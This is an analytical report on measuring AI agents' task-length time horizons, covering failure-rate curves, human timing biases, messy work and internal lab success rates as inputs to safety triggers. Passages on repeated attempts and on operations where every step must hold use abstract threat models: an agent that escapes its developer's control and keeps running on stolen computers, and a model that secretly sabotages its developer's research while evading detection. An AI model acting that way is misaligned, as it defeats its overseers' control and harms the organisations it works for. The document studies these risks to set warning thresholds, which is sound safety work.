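Here t is the task length, s sets the scale, and κ sets the shape. When κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, as Ord hypothesized. When κ is below 1, the rate falls during the task, and when it is above 1, the rate rises. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* reports that Fergus Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. In February 2026 Ord withdrew his hypothesis, writing that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life" and that their failure rates decline during a task.

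The Weibull curve accounts for the measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons better than a constant failure rate does. With shape parameters of 0.6 to 0.9, the 50% horizon is 3.5 to 6.6 times as long as the 80% horizon, compared with 3.1 times under a constant rate. But the same parameters make the 50% horizon anywhere from 110 to about 1,200 times as long as the 99% horizon, so forecasts at high reliability are less certain.

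A falling curve doesn't prove that an agent's failure rate falls during a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks in a suite and 16 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate within each task. Its average success rate is 73% on one-hour tasks, 45% on four-hour tasks and 25% on 16-hour tasks. A single curve through these averages would imply that the agent has a 27% chance of failing in the first hour but only about 5% in each hour between the fourth and the sixteenth. The rate seems to fall because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier half.

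The November 2026 paper proves a general version of this. If the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's logistic curve can be produced exactly by a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates, or by a mixture in which failure becomes more likely as each task goes on. Measuring the curve more precisely can't distinguish these cases. Almost every 50% horizon METR has published is more than four times the matching 80% horizon, so the retraction may be correct, but it can't be confirmed from the curve that prompted it.

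The distinction matters to people who would have to stop an agent. If the failure rate really falls, an agent that has escaped its developer's control and survived the first day is more likely to survive the second than it was to survive the first. If the agent is just better at some tasks than others, surviving the first day is only evidence that it picked one it was good at.

### What repeated runs add

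Running an agent twice on the same task gives information that a single run can't. If an agent either always or never succeeds at a given task, both runs succeed as often as a single run does. If the failure rate is constant within each task, the chance that both runs succeed is the same as the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then succeed twice in a row half the time on six-hour tasks. If the failure rate rises during tasks, the agent would reach that rate on tasks longer than six hours, and if it falls, on shorter ones.

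*Within-task hazards of AI agents* applies this test to METR's published runs. It finds no good evidence for any model that the failure rate falls during a task. For the five strongest models in the TH1 data, the rate seems to rise, as it would if mistakes built up. In the TH1.1 data, it seems to rise for nine of the ten strongest models, but for none when the analysis includes only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

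The result also depends on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm, such as that runs of the same task have only its difficulty in common. Even a rising rate might mean only that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. Testing this would require experiments that cut the same task to several lengths. According to the paper, AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, and the author checked it.

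Repeated runs also measure reliability directly. The paper cites an estimate that the task length at which four runs in a row all succeed half the time is about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. With a fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, it would be about seven times shorter if all tasks of the same length were equally hard and the runs were independent. Agents are therefore much more consistent on individual tasks than an average success rate suggests.

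An 80% horizon can mean two things. METR's version is the task length at which the average success rate over all tasks of that length is 80%. The other is the length at which an agent completes a typical task 80% of the time, which is longer because it leaves out the unusually hard tasks. The statistician Jonas Moss found that the choice changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings. A commitment that uses an 80% horizon needs to specify which definition applies.

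The same ambiguity explains how GPT-5 could have a 99% horizon of about half a minute, by the logistic formula, and still be dependable on some long tasks. It succeeded in all six runs on about a third of METR's tasks of roughly two hours. That doesn't establish 99% reliability, since an agent that succeeds 61% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all six runs. Still, a developer who relied on the half-minute figure would miss the possibility that the agent nearly always completes a particular dangerous task.

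### When one success is enough

The success rate in a trigger should depend on how much a failed attempt sets back the person or agent causing the harm. Someone trying to break into a company's network can relaunch an agent each time it fails. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success. Even at 10% per attempt, 22 attempts have a 90% chance.

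Real attempts at the same task aren't independent, because each run uses the same model with the same gaps in its skills. Suppose an agent always succeeds at a third of tasks, never succeeds at another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest. Its first attempts succeed 50% of the time overall. After five attempts at each task, it has succeeded at 66% of them, compared with 97% if every attempt had an independent 50% chance. No number of attempts will take it above 67%.

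An attacker can get around some of this by changing the model, the scaffold or the instructions, which makes attempts less alike. An attacker who doesn't care which company to breach can also move on to another target, which is a new task with its own difficulty. Repeated attempts help much less against a single well-defended target, and each failure may alert the defenders.

A 50% horizon may give the warning too late for harms of this kind. The table shows how the projected date for a one-month task (167 hours) changes with the success rate. The projection starts from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and assumes a fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons and a doubling time of 131 days.

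| Success rate wanted on 167-hour tasks | 50% horizon this requires | Doublings from 12 hours | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 hours | 0.1 | February 2026 |
| 50% | 167 hours | 3.8 | June 2027 |
| 80% | 835 hours | 6.1 | April 2028 |
| 99% | About 35,000 hours | 11.5 | March 2030 |

The 10% row is the weakest evidence, because it applies the curve to tasks more than five times as long as any in TH1.1. But a 50% horizon several doublings below its trigger shouldn't greatly reassure a developer worried about cheap, repeatable attacks.

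### When every step must hold

Other harms require a long run without a serious mistake. A model that secretly sabotages its developer's research has to avoid detection every time, and one that keeps itself running on stolen computers can lose everything through one error. If such an operation takes ten steps, an agent with an 80% chance of succeeding at each step completes all ten 11% of the time, and an agent with a 99% chance does so 90% of the time.

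An agent that can notice and retry a failed step doesn't need as high a success rate on each attempt. One independent retry raises a step's success rate from 80% to 96%, and the chance of completing all ten steps to 66%. The relevant success rate therefore depends on whether the agent can recognise its own failures and whether the situation allows a second attempt.

AI research falls between the two kinds of harm. A failed experiment wastes computing time and little else, provided someone notices the failure. Because people check the results, OpenAI can get value from agents that fail at more than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks. Research without those checks would need a higher success rate, and rameznaam estimates that the 80% horizons on the companies' internal work are only minutes long.

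Nobody can yet measure horizons at the very high success rates that apply when every step must succeed. Kwa and colleagues could not confidently estimate horizons even at 95%. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, an evaluator would need it to pass about 300 different tasks of similar length without a failure, but TH1.1 has only 228 tasks across all lengths. Faulty tasks would also distort the result. If a scoring mistake made 2% of tasks impossible, a perfect agent would score 98% and have no 99% horizon.

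METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends have been so alike. But the test tasks may make agents look more reliable than they would be in a real operation. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin warns against reading too much into the 80% figures as well, citing METR's own statement that very few of its tasks punish mistakes. On most tasks, an agent that runs a wrong command can run another.

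## Estimating how long the tasks take people

The hours in a developer's trigger are hours of human work, whatever success rate the developer chooses. If METR's testers had done every task in half the time, every horizon would be half as long, and the trend would reach a fixed trigger one doubling time later. The crossing date therefore depends on whom METR timed and how it estimated times for tasks where it had no usable ones.

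### The testers

Most of the testers were outside contractors. Kwa and colleagues report that the testers had about five years of relevant experience on average and that most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They knew their field but were new to the particular code. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating.

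Kwa and colleagues call this missing knowledge "context." When the maintainer of a software package fixes a bug, she may guess the cause from earlier bugs, know where in the code to look, and know whether her employer would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. A contractor has to work all of this out. METR chose tasks that need little context, but in the 50 recordings it watched, testers still spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port.

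METR's own employees timed the shortest tasks, the 66 single steps in SWAA. They used a web app that started the clock only after they had read the general instructions, because METR's usual setup can add tens of seconds. The contractors' times on longer tasks include reading the instructions. This difference mainly affects the results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which could do little beyond the shortest tasks. It could make growth since 2019 look slightly too fast, but it has little effect on the trend since 2023.

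Witkin accuses METR of staking its results on "an exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers" and of not being upfront about it. The sample is small. Contractors made about 460 attempts at the HCAST tasks and succeeded in 286, just under four successes for each task with a measured time. But METR's paper discloses the testers' credentials, and a bias that made all of them equally fast would shift the level of the trend but not its slope.

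### Contractors against maintainers

Kwa and colleagues tested how much context matters on five real problems from one of METR's own code repositories, which models could not have seen in training. They split one problem in two because it contained separate pieces of work. Maintainers of the code solved the problems as part of their jobs, and contractors and three AI models also tried them. The maintainers graded the contractors' and models' solutions as they would a colleague's, from 0 for a solution that needed a fundamental rewrite to 1 for one they could accept as it was.

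In one problem, the program that draws METR's success curves crashed because it couldn't find a file. A maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and a contractor in 81. In a harder one, a statistical routine failed to reweight the agents' runs. A maintainer needed 20 minutes, while a contractor spent 113 and produced a solution that wasn't usable without changes. Across the problems, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long.

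The models did worse than we would expect from the maintainers' times. OpenAI's o1 had a 50% horizon of 39 minutes. With a slope of 1, METR's curve gives it a 66% chance of success on a 20-minute task and a 26% chance on a 113-minute one. It scored zero on all five attempts at the reweighting problem. If the attempts were independent, five failures would happen less than 1% of the time at a 66% success rate and about 23% of the time at a 26% success rate.

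The crash gives the opposite result. o1 averaged 0.875 on it, close to the 89% the curve predicts for a 5-minute task and far above the 33% it predicts for an 81-minute one. But all three models scored zero or almost zero on four of the six pieces of work. Kwa and colleagues conclude only that the results are "not inconsistent" with contractor time, and suggest that horizons correspond better to the labour of someone with little context.

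The experiment is also too small to show whether the gap stays proportional on longer jobs. On the two problems described here, the contractor took 76 and 93 minutes longer than the maintainer, which looks more like a fixed amount of time spent learning the code than a fixed ratio. An extra hour and a half would hardly matter on a week-long job. The SWE-bench results also suggest a fixed amount, because estimates for an engineer who already knew the code were lower than contractor times mainly on the easiest tasks.

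If learning the code takes the same time for every task, horizons in maintainer time grow faster than METR's do. For example, if it always takes 90 minutes, a rise from 3 to 12 hours in contractor time (two doublings) is a rise from 1.5 to 10.5 hours in maintainer time (2.8 doublings). But longer jobs usually depend on more of a company's history and habits, so the learning time probably grows too.

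### Lengths that nobody timed

METR estimated the lengths of the 21 untimed tasks in TH1 from similar tasks and from trial runs by its staff under looser conditions. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of all tasks in TH1.1, or about 66, have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If both counts use the same definition, METR relied on estimates for 84% of these long tasks but only about a fifth of the shorter ones.

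Estimates can be badly wrong. The blogger abstractapplic (2025), in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, found that METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of a task he had contributed and 10 hours for the hard version. Kwa replied that METR had made as few tasks as it could while keeping the margins of error acceptable, because good tasks are very expensive to create. TH2 also seems to rely on estimates, since Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) refers to tasks "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones.

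Kwa and colleagues checked how noisy human times would affect their forecast by multiplying each task's length by a separate random factor, drawn from the spread in testers' times. These errors partly cancel, because some tasks come out too long and others too short. The check does not cover consistent errors, such as an expert's tendency to overestimate long tasks.

A consistent error in the estimates for long tasks would change the slope of the trend as well as its level, because long tasks determine the horizons of strong models but have little influence on those of weak ones. The two-point trend from GPT-4, at 4 minutes, to Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, has a doubling time of 141 days and reaches 167 hours in July 2027. If the long tasks take half as long as METR estimated, Opus 4.6's horizon is 6 hours, the doubling time is 163 days, and the trend reaches 167 hours in spring 2028.

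The eight-hour length of the RE-Bench research problems is a time limit, not a measurement of how long people took. METR gave people eight hours to get the best score they could and based the agents' target score on their average. These people could use AI tools, so the target may be higher than if they had worked unaided.

### Attempts that failed

METR calculates a task's length only from attempts that succeeded. Suppose five people try a task. Two finish, in 4 and 6 hours, and the other three give up but would have needed 10, 15 and 20 hours. METR's method gives a length of 4.9 hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times. If all five had finished, the geometric mean would have been 9.4 hours. The method therefore underestimates the task's length by about half, and so underestimates the horizon of an agent that can do the task.

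Kwa and colleagues left out the failures partly because working out how the chance of success rises with time would take many more attempts per task. They also thought that many failures were weak evidence of a task's difficulty for AI. Some testers lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps because of interruptions or boredom.

The pay scheme made this worse. Contractors earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other testers. METR wanted as many successful attempts as possible, so the scheme rewarded people for guessing quickly or for dropping a hard task for one where they expected to earn more. According to a review on the programming blog emptysqua.re, people also had an eight-hour limit, while agents had no time limit. Anyone who needed ten hours counted as a failure, so only faster people's times went into the average.

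The bias is largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues therefore have less confidence in the lengths of these tasks, and think they may be underestimating how fast models improve. Underestimation is the dangerous error for a warning system, because a model's actual horizon could pass the trigger before its measured horizon does.

Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon for the human testers by the same standard. They expected about eight hours, because METR paid testers for up to eight hours per task, but the result was about an hour and a half. They thought this was artificially low, because the pay scheme caused many of the failures. Taken literally, it would mean that o3, with its horizon of 110 minutes, had already overtaken skilled professionals in 2025.

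*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes using the human success rates anyway, by comparing an agent with people at each task length. People also succeed less often on longer tasks, so requiring an agent to succeed at half of them sets a standard that people may not meet. With this comparison, the paper projects that agents will match people in roughly 2026 or 2027. It says METR plays down the human success rates because testers had poor incentives to finish long tasks, but argues that imperfect human data are still a better guide than a fixed success rate.

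A horizon defined this way has no upper limit, because an agent whose success rate falls no faster than people's never drops to their level, however long the task. In *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the critic accepts that the estimates are "quite sensitive" to the human data and that METR needs better data, but adds that using a stronger group of people moved the projected date only from early 2026 to late 2026. METR's objection seems right if the horizon is used to decide when safeguards are needed, because a developer could not base that decision on a comparison with people whom the pay scheme encouraged to quit.

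### The reanalysis of November 2026

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that treating the human times as exact makes METR's confidence intervals too narrow. METR wrote in its March 2026 note that letting a task's difficulty for AI differ from its human time seemed "relatively unlikely" to move horizons outside their intervals. Nguyen and Fithian's spline later supported this, except for some models of the GPT-4 era.

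On 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler published a more direct test on the discussion site LessWrong, recalculating horizons and doubling times to allow for failed attempts, the small number of attempts per task, and tasks that no tester completed. The intervals widened by 14%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, which brings a crossing date forward by about seven to ten weeks at 131 days per doubling. According to the post, if the whole group of testers were unusually fast or slow, by as much as one tester typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would move the date by about five months. A 10% change in the doubling time would move the date for a one-month horizon by about seven weeks.

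The analysis could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger testers. If METR had, and ordinary testers would have taken twice as long on the long tasks but the same time on the short ones, Opus 4.6's horizon would be 24 hours instead of 12, while GPT-4's would still be 4 minutes. The doubling time would fall from 141 days to 125, and the trend would reach a one-month horizon in January 2027 instead of July. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

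Even if METR assigned testers at random, counting only successes can mean that the times for longer tasks come from more skilled people, because mostly the strongest people finish the hardest tasks. So the robust doubling time is reassuring about random error in the human times and about errors that affect short and long tasks alike, but less reassuring about this difference in skill.

### Whose hours to use in a trigger

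These errors are all smaller than the difference between a contractor's time and a maintainer's. A developer that sets a trigger of 167 hours has to decide whether it means 167 hours for a newcomer or for someone who knows the work. If the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as experts at every task length, 167 hours of METR's contractor time would be only 9 to 33 hours of expert time. The table projects when each version of the trigger would be reached, starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. The tenfold row uses the gap that rameznaam cites between a generally skilled programmer and an expert in the field.

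| What 167 hours means | Length in METR's hours | Crossing date at 131 days per doubling | At 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor time | 167 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| Expert time, experts 5 times as fast | 835 | April 2028 | July 2029 |
| Expert time, 10 times as fast | 1,670 | August 2028 | February 2030 |
| Expert time, 18 times as fast | About 3,000 | December 2028 | August 2030 |

The later dates assume that the ratio measured on small bugs also holds for a month's work. If newcomers instead spend a fixed two weeks settling in, a job that takes an expert 167 hours takes them 247, and the crossing date moves by only about ten weeks, to the end of August 2027. Nobody has timed both groups on jobs that long, so a developer that uses expert time to justify waiting until late 2028 is guessing that the ratio holds.

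Anthropic's old checkpoint already had this ambiguity, since it referred to tasks that take "an expert" two to eight hours. If an expert is one of METR's contractors, Opus 4.6 passed it with a 12-hour horizon. But someone who already knows the code would need somewhere between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours for the same tasks, so by that definition the model had at best barely reached the two-hour minimum.

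Expert time is the natural unit for AI research inside a company, where an agent replaces people who know the code. OpenAI sorts its research tasks by estimated hours, which are probably closer to expert time than to the times of METR's testers. This may explain part of the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps that rameznaam found between benchmark horizons and the records of OpenAI and Google. If experts are ten times as fast as METR's testers, those gaps shrink to about three- and fourfold.

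Contractor time better fits an attacker who has never seen the target's systems, and Anthropic's threshold about an entry-level researcher, who would arrive without knowing the company's code. METR's trend exists only in contractor time, so a developer that has to show its model is safe would do better to use that unit and accept the earlier date. To use expert time, the developer would first have to pay its own experts to do some of the long tasks while being timed, which would take them away from the research the gate is meant to protect.

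## Allowing for messy work without clear feedback

After deciding whose hours its trigger counts, a developer still has to decide what kind of work those hours cover. METR's tasks come with written instructions and a program that scores the result, but much of the work inside a company has neither. Messy work has features that tests usually lack, such as unclear goals, changing surroundings and no automatic check of success. If agents are worse at messy work by a constant factor, the trend has a level error. If they are also improving at it more slowly, the trend has a slope error too, which matters more for distant triggers.

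### What the tests leave out

In METR's 56-minute data-conversion task, the agent has example files in both formats and can check its script against them. In an office, the same job might start with a colleague asking for "a cleaner export". The agent would have to find out who depends on the old format, the colleague might change her mind halfway through, and a wrong column might go unnoticed for a month. Lee adds that people may not agree on whether the finished work is good.

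METR openly lists the differences between its tasks and real ones, and Witkin quotes the list. Because a program has to score every answer, the tasks restrict the form a solution can take and leave little need for value judgements. None involves cooperating or competing with other AI agents. None of the single-step SWAA tasks, and few of the HCAST tasks, require an agent to economise on a scarce resource. An agent that can't finish tidy jobs of a given length probably can't finish messy ones either, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no information about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. But METR's list doesn't show how much to reduce the measured task length to account for messiness, or whether that amount is changing.

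Agents do better on the least messy work than a naive reading of their horizons would predict. Cotra describes agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or ported a very large game, which would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but this was in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours. Each of these jobs has a very detailed specification, and a compiler can be tested by checking whether it translates programs correctly. A single horizon can therefore greatly understate agents' ability on some month-long jobs and greatly overstate it on others.

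### Sixteen factors

Kwa and colleagues tested whether messiness affected agents' performance within their own suite. They scored the 104 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 factors that separate test tasks from hard real ones, including whether resources are limited, whether the problem is novel, and whether the environment changes while the agent works. Among tasks that take people equally long, agents did worse on the messier ones. In the transcripts, agents still struggled when they had no clear feedback or had to seek out information they hadn't been given.

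The researchers then found that agents improved at a similar pace on the messier and tidier tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This suggests that messiness causes an error in the level of the trend, and that the doubling time also holds for messier work.

A comparison within one benchmark is weak evidence for that conclusion. A program scores all 104 tasks, so the messier half is messy only relative to the rest of the suite. No task involves work alongside other agents or work that only a person can judge, so the comparison provides no evidence about either.

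The halves are also small. The full suite gave a doubling time accurate only to within about 20% in either direction, and an estimate from half the tasks must be less precise. The doubling time could have been 20% longer on the messier tasks without the test detecting it. For a trigger 3.8 doublings away, a doubling time of 250 days instead of 207 delays the crossing by about five months.

The models date from 2019 to early 2025, so the test also misses most of the recent growth in reinforcement learning. Newsroom America notes that this kind of training is harder to use where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. This is a reason to expect that the gap between tidy and messy work has widened since the test. Kwa and colleagues did not rule out a meaningfully slower trend on the tasks that make up a software engineer's job. They suggested that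 accurate forecasts might require more realistic, purpose-built benchmarks.

### When people review what a program has passed

Another way to see the effect of automatic scoring is to have people judge the same work. METR did this with SWE-bench, a set of problems from open-source projects where a solution passes if the software then behaves correctly in a set of tests. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass.

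Code can pass every test and still be hard to read, ignore the project's conventions, or fix a symptom but not its cause. Maintainers also reject some code written by people, so not all rejections of AI code are due to AI's shortcomings.

The effect on a horizon depends on the success rate used to define it. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 1, and maintainers reject half of its passing solutions at every task length. Maintainers then accept its solutions to 25% of 12-hour tasks. Under automatic scoring, its success rate would not fall to 25% until the tasks took 36 hours. Human review therefore shortens the 25% horizon from 36 hours to 12, a loss of 1.6 doublings.

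Even if the agent passed the tests every time, maintainers would accept only half of its work. No task would be short enough to give it better than even odds, so it would have no time horizon at a 50% success rate. Maintainers presumably reject less of the simplest work, which would give the agent some horizon. Even so, a developer that counts only accepted work can't convert a benchmark horizon by dividing it by a fixed number.

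We also can't tell from one rejection rate whether the slope is right for useful work. If maintainers keep rejecting half of the passing solutions as models improve, the doubling time is about right. If training mostly teaches models to satisfy the tests, the rejected share will rise and useful work will grow more slowly than the chart suggests.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. But in November OpenAI published success rates for the work its researchers actually give to agents, and even in October, agents completed fewer than half of the tasks that take people two to four hours. The gap may be partly because the definition covers only well-defined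 tasks.

Success rates by type of work only partly fit the idea that feedback is what matters. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, where problems quickly show up in the numbers, but at only 35% of those that involved launching the runs. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the post, also gives rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication tasks, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

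The lowest rate, 25%, was for code that serves models to users. Engineers can run that code and time it, so it gives clearer feedback than a written answer to a colleague's question. Something other than unclear feedback must make it hard, perhaps the amount of existing software it has to fit into. A developer can't assume that agents will be good at every job with a measurable result.

Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon in September, but it covered only one period. Naam used both companies' charts to estimate 80% horizons of nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times shorter than those based on benchmarks.

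Naam accepts that a gap of that size doesn't invalidate the forecasts, because under exponential growth even a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about two years. His argument therefore also depends on the gap widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

### Is the gap widening?

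OpenAI's rates for March and October allow a rough check. The table includes 80% horizons on OpenAI's research tasks, read from the same fitted curves as the 50% horizons.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 18 months |

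The same data support both sides. At 50% success, the horizon on OpenAI's own work doubles almost as fast as in recent benchmark trends. At 80%, it has hardly moved, as Naam argues. OpenAI's internal capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By the rule of thumb of five points per doubling, the horizon should have doubled 1.9 times in the seven months. In the table, it doubled 1.4 times at 50% success and 0.4 times at 80%. The ratio of the predicted horizon to the measured one therefore grew about 1.4-fold at 50% success and almost threefold at 80%.

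The 80% row is much less reliable. The tasks in both bands take far longer than 15 minutes, so the curve has to be extrapolated a long way to reach 80%, and a small change in its slope changes the estimate a lot. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. If they had completed 37%, it would be under 10 minutes. The 50% horizon stays between 2.1 and 2.3 hours in both cases.

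Naam has OpenAI's monthly figures for a range of task lengths, so his estimate should be steadier than this one. But four months is a short period for judging a trend, and OpenAI changed its method between its September and November posts.

The choice has a large effect on the projected date for a distant trigger. Suppose a developer sets its trigger at 167 hours of this kind of work with 80% success. If the 80% horizon keeps doubling every 18 months, the trend reaches the trigger around 2040. With the steeper curve, the horizon doubles about every seven and a half months and reaches the trigger in 2032. A difference of two percentage points in one success rate therefore moves the date by about eight years.

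The projection at 50% success is less sensitive to the doubling time. Starting from 2.2 hours in October 2026, reaching 167 hours takes 6.2 doublings. The trend gets there in May 2029 if each doubling takes five months, and in January 2029 if each takes METR's 131 days. On the benchmark trend, starting from the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own model, the date was April 2027. The dates for tidy and messy work are therefore about two years apart with either doubling time. Part of that gap is probably due to the difference between expert and contractor time.

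### Which tasks, and who decides that they succeeded

Within a suite, METR gives every model the same tasks, but OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed as the models improved. According to the Russian report, agent working time per researcher rose from half an eight-hour day to 5.7 such days. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once. With about eleven times as much work delegated, the mix of tasks probably changed too.

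At OpenAI's own success rates, agents would succeed at 52% of a team's tasks if half were monitoring and half were serving code. If monitoring fell to a quarter and serving code made up the rest, the same agents would succeed at about 39%. That 13-point drop is more than half the improvement OpenAI reported between March and October.

The bias could be in either direction. As researchers come to trust agents more, they will give them harder and vaguer tasks, which hides progress and makes the gap to the benchmarks appear to widen. But researchers who have learned what agents can't do will stop giving them those tasks, which raises the success rate without any progress. Naam's claim that the gap is widening holds only if the tasks have stayed about equally hard. OpenAI could test this by giving its newest agents a fixed sample of the tasks from March.

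The results also depend on how OpenAI counts successes, and it describes both the task lengths and the success rates as estimates. TechRadar reports that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that require substantial human correction, so a lenient judge would count too many successes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, an article on the September post, reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. In November, OpenAI described its rates as covering work that agents complete on their own. A developer comparing the two posts would have to account for human help before treating any change as progress.

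Naam raised OpenAI's figure to correct for some errors that make agents look worse than they are, including ambiguous or impossible tasks and faults in the tools that agents used. With a slope of 1, impossible tasks lower an 80% horizon much more than a 50% horizon. If a tenth of the tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which halves its 80% horizon but lowers its 50% horizon by only a fifth. If 15% are impossible, the 80% horizon falls to a quarter, and if 20% are, it falls to zero. Naam reports that the uncertainty in his adjustment hardly changes his conclusions, but the adjustment depends on an estimate of how many tasks were impossible, and an 80% horizon is unusually sensitive to that estimate.

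The two kinds of bad task also need different treatment. It makes sense to leave out tasks with broken tools or impossible requests, because they reveal little about an agent. Ambiguous requests, however, are part of what makes real work messy, and a capable employee responds to them by asking what they mean. A developer that removes these tasks to get a fairer score also removes part of what it wanted to measure.

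Naam's comparison also has a weakness on the benchmark side, because its benchmark horizons are converted from capability-index scores. If the conversion now overstates horizons by a factor of two, the 33-fold gap would shrink to about 17-fold.

The evidence for a level error is strong. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on the easier, more verifiable ones in METR's original suite, though people disagree about how to interpret the difference. The evidence for a slope error is weak because it comes mainly from the 80% horizon at one company over a few months. For a trigger meant to indicate automated research, the safest approach is to keep the doubling time and shift the level by the gap measured on the developer's own work. If the developer has to show that its model is safe, it should use the smallest gap its data allow.

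### Tasks that need judgement

A developer can't account for every part of research by adjusting the number of hours in a threshold. Kinniment and colleagues therefore included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, according to Newsroom America, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The results of the exercise in designing new tests of AI are harder to interpret. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, yet METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These assessments can both be true if a design can clear the bar without being good enough for a researcher to want to use it. If so, models have improved a lot in a year but still haven't produced anything that METR's researchers would use.

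A scale of this kind can't predict when a threshold will be crossed, because the number of doublings between "clearly below" and "borderline above" is unknown. Time is a reasonable measure of difficulty for a job made of many steps, but a weak one for a job that depends on picking the right idea. A person who took three times as long over a design would not necessarily produce a better one. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

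OpenAI's researchers gave a similar account. Safety and post-training researchers (post-training refines a model after its main training) credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although models helped to carry them out. Some specialists in pre-training, the main stage, had developed solutions with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and one recalled that it had suggested important ideas. Staff still thought they were better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One pre-training specialist doubted that this advantage would last long.

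Agents' weak research judgement could therefore limit a research speed-up even after they can do tasks with clear feedback that take a person a month. Their judgement could also improve enough to remove that limit without any change on METR's chart. A developer whose threshold concerns AI research needs a second indicator beside the time horizon, such as the share of its agents' research proposals that its staff choose to pursue.

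## Testing whether the trend carries over to dangerous tasks

METR's tasks are harmless ones from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A developer worried about cyberattacks, self-replication or biological weapons needs to know whether those abilities grow along with programming ability. AI research is the dangerous domain closest to METR's tasks, and the main doubt is whether the trend holds for messier work. The other three are less similar to METR's tasks, and among them researchers have directly measured time horizons only for cyberattacks.

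### What must hold for the warning to transfer

A software horizon can stand in for a dangerous one under three conditions:

- Human time predicts difficulty. If agents fail no more often at dangerous tasks that take people longer, no task length marks the limit of what they can do.
- Someone knows the ratio between the two horizons.
- The two horizons grow at a similar pace, so that the ratio stays the same until the crossing date.

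The earlier formula for the crossing date then needs only two changes:

D = D₀ + dₓ × log₂(r × H* ÷ H₀)

- r is how many times shorter the leading model's horizon is in the dangerous domain than in software.
- dₓ is the doubling time in the dangerous domain.

The other symbols keep their earlier meanings, with H₀ measured on software.

An error in r shifts the trend line up or down, while an error in dₓ changes its slope. If the time horizon on dangerous tasks is a quarter of the horizon on software tasks, but the forecast treats them as equal, the projected date will be two doubling times too early.

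Skills that look alike can have very different values of r. Computers overtook the best human players at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at poker between 2017 and 2019.

### METR's comparison across domains

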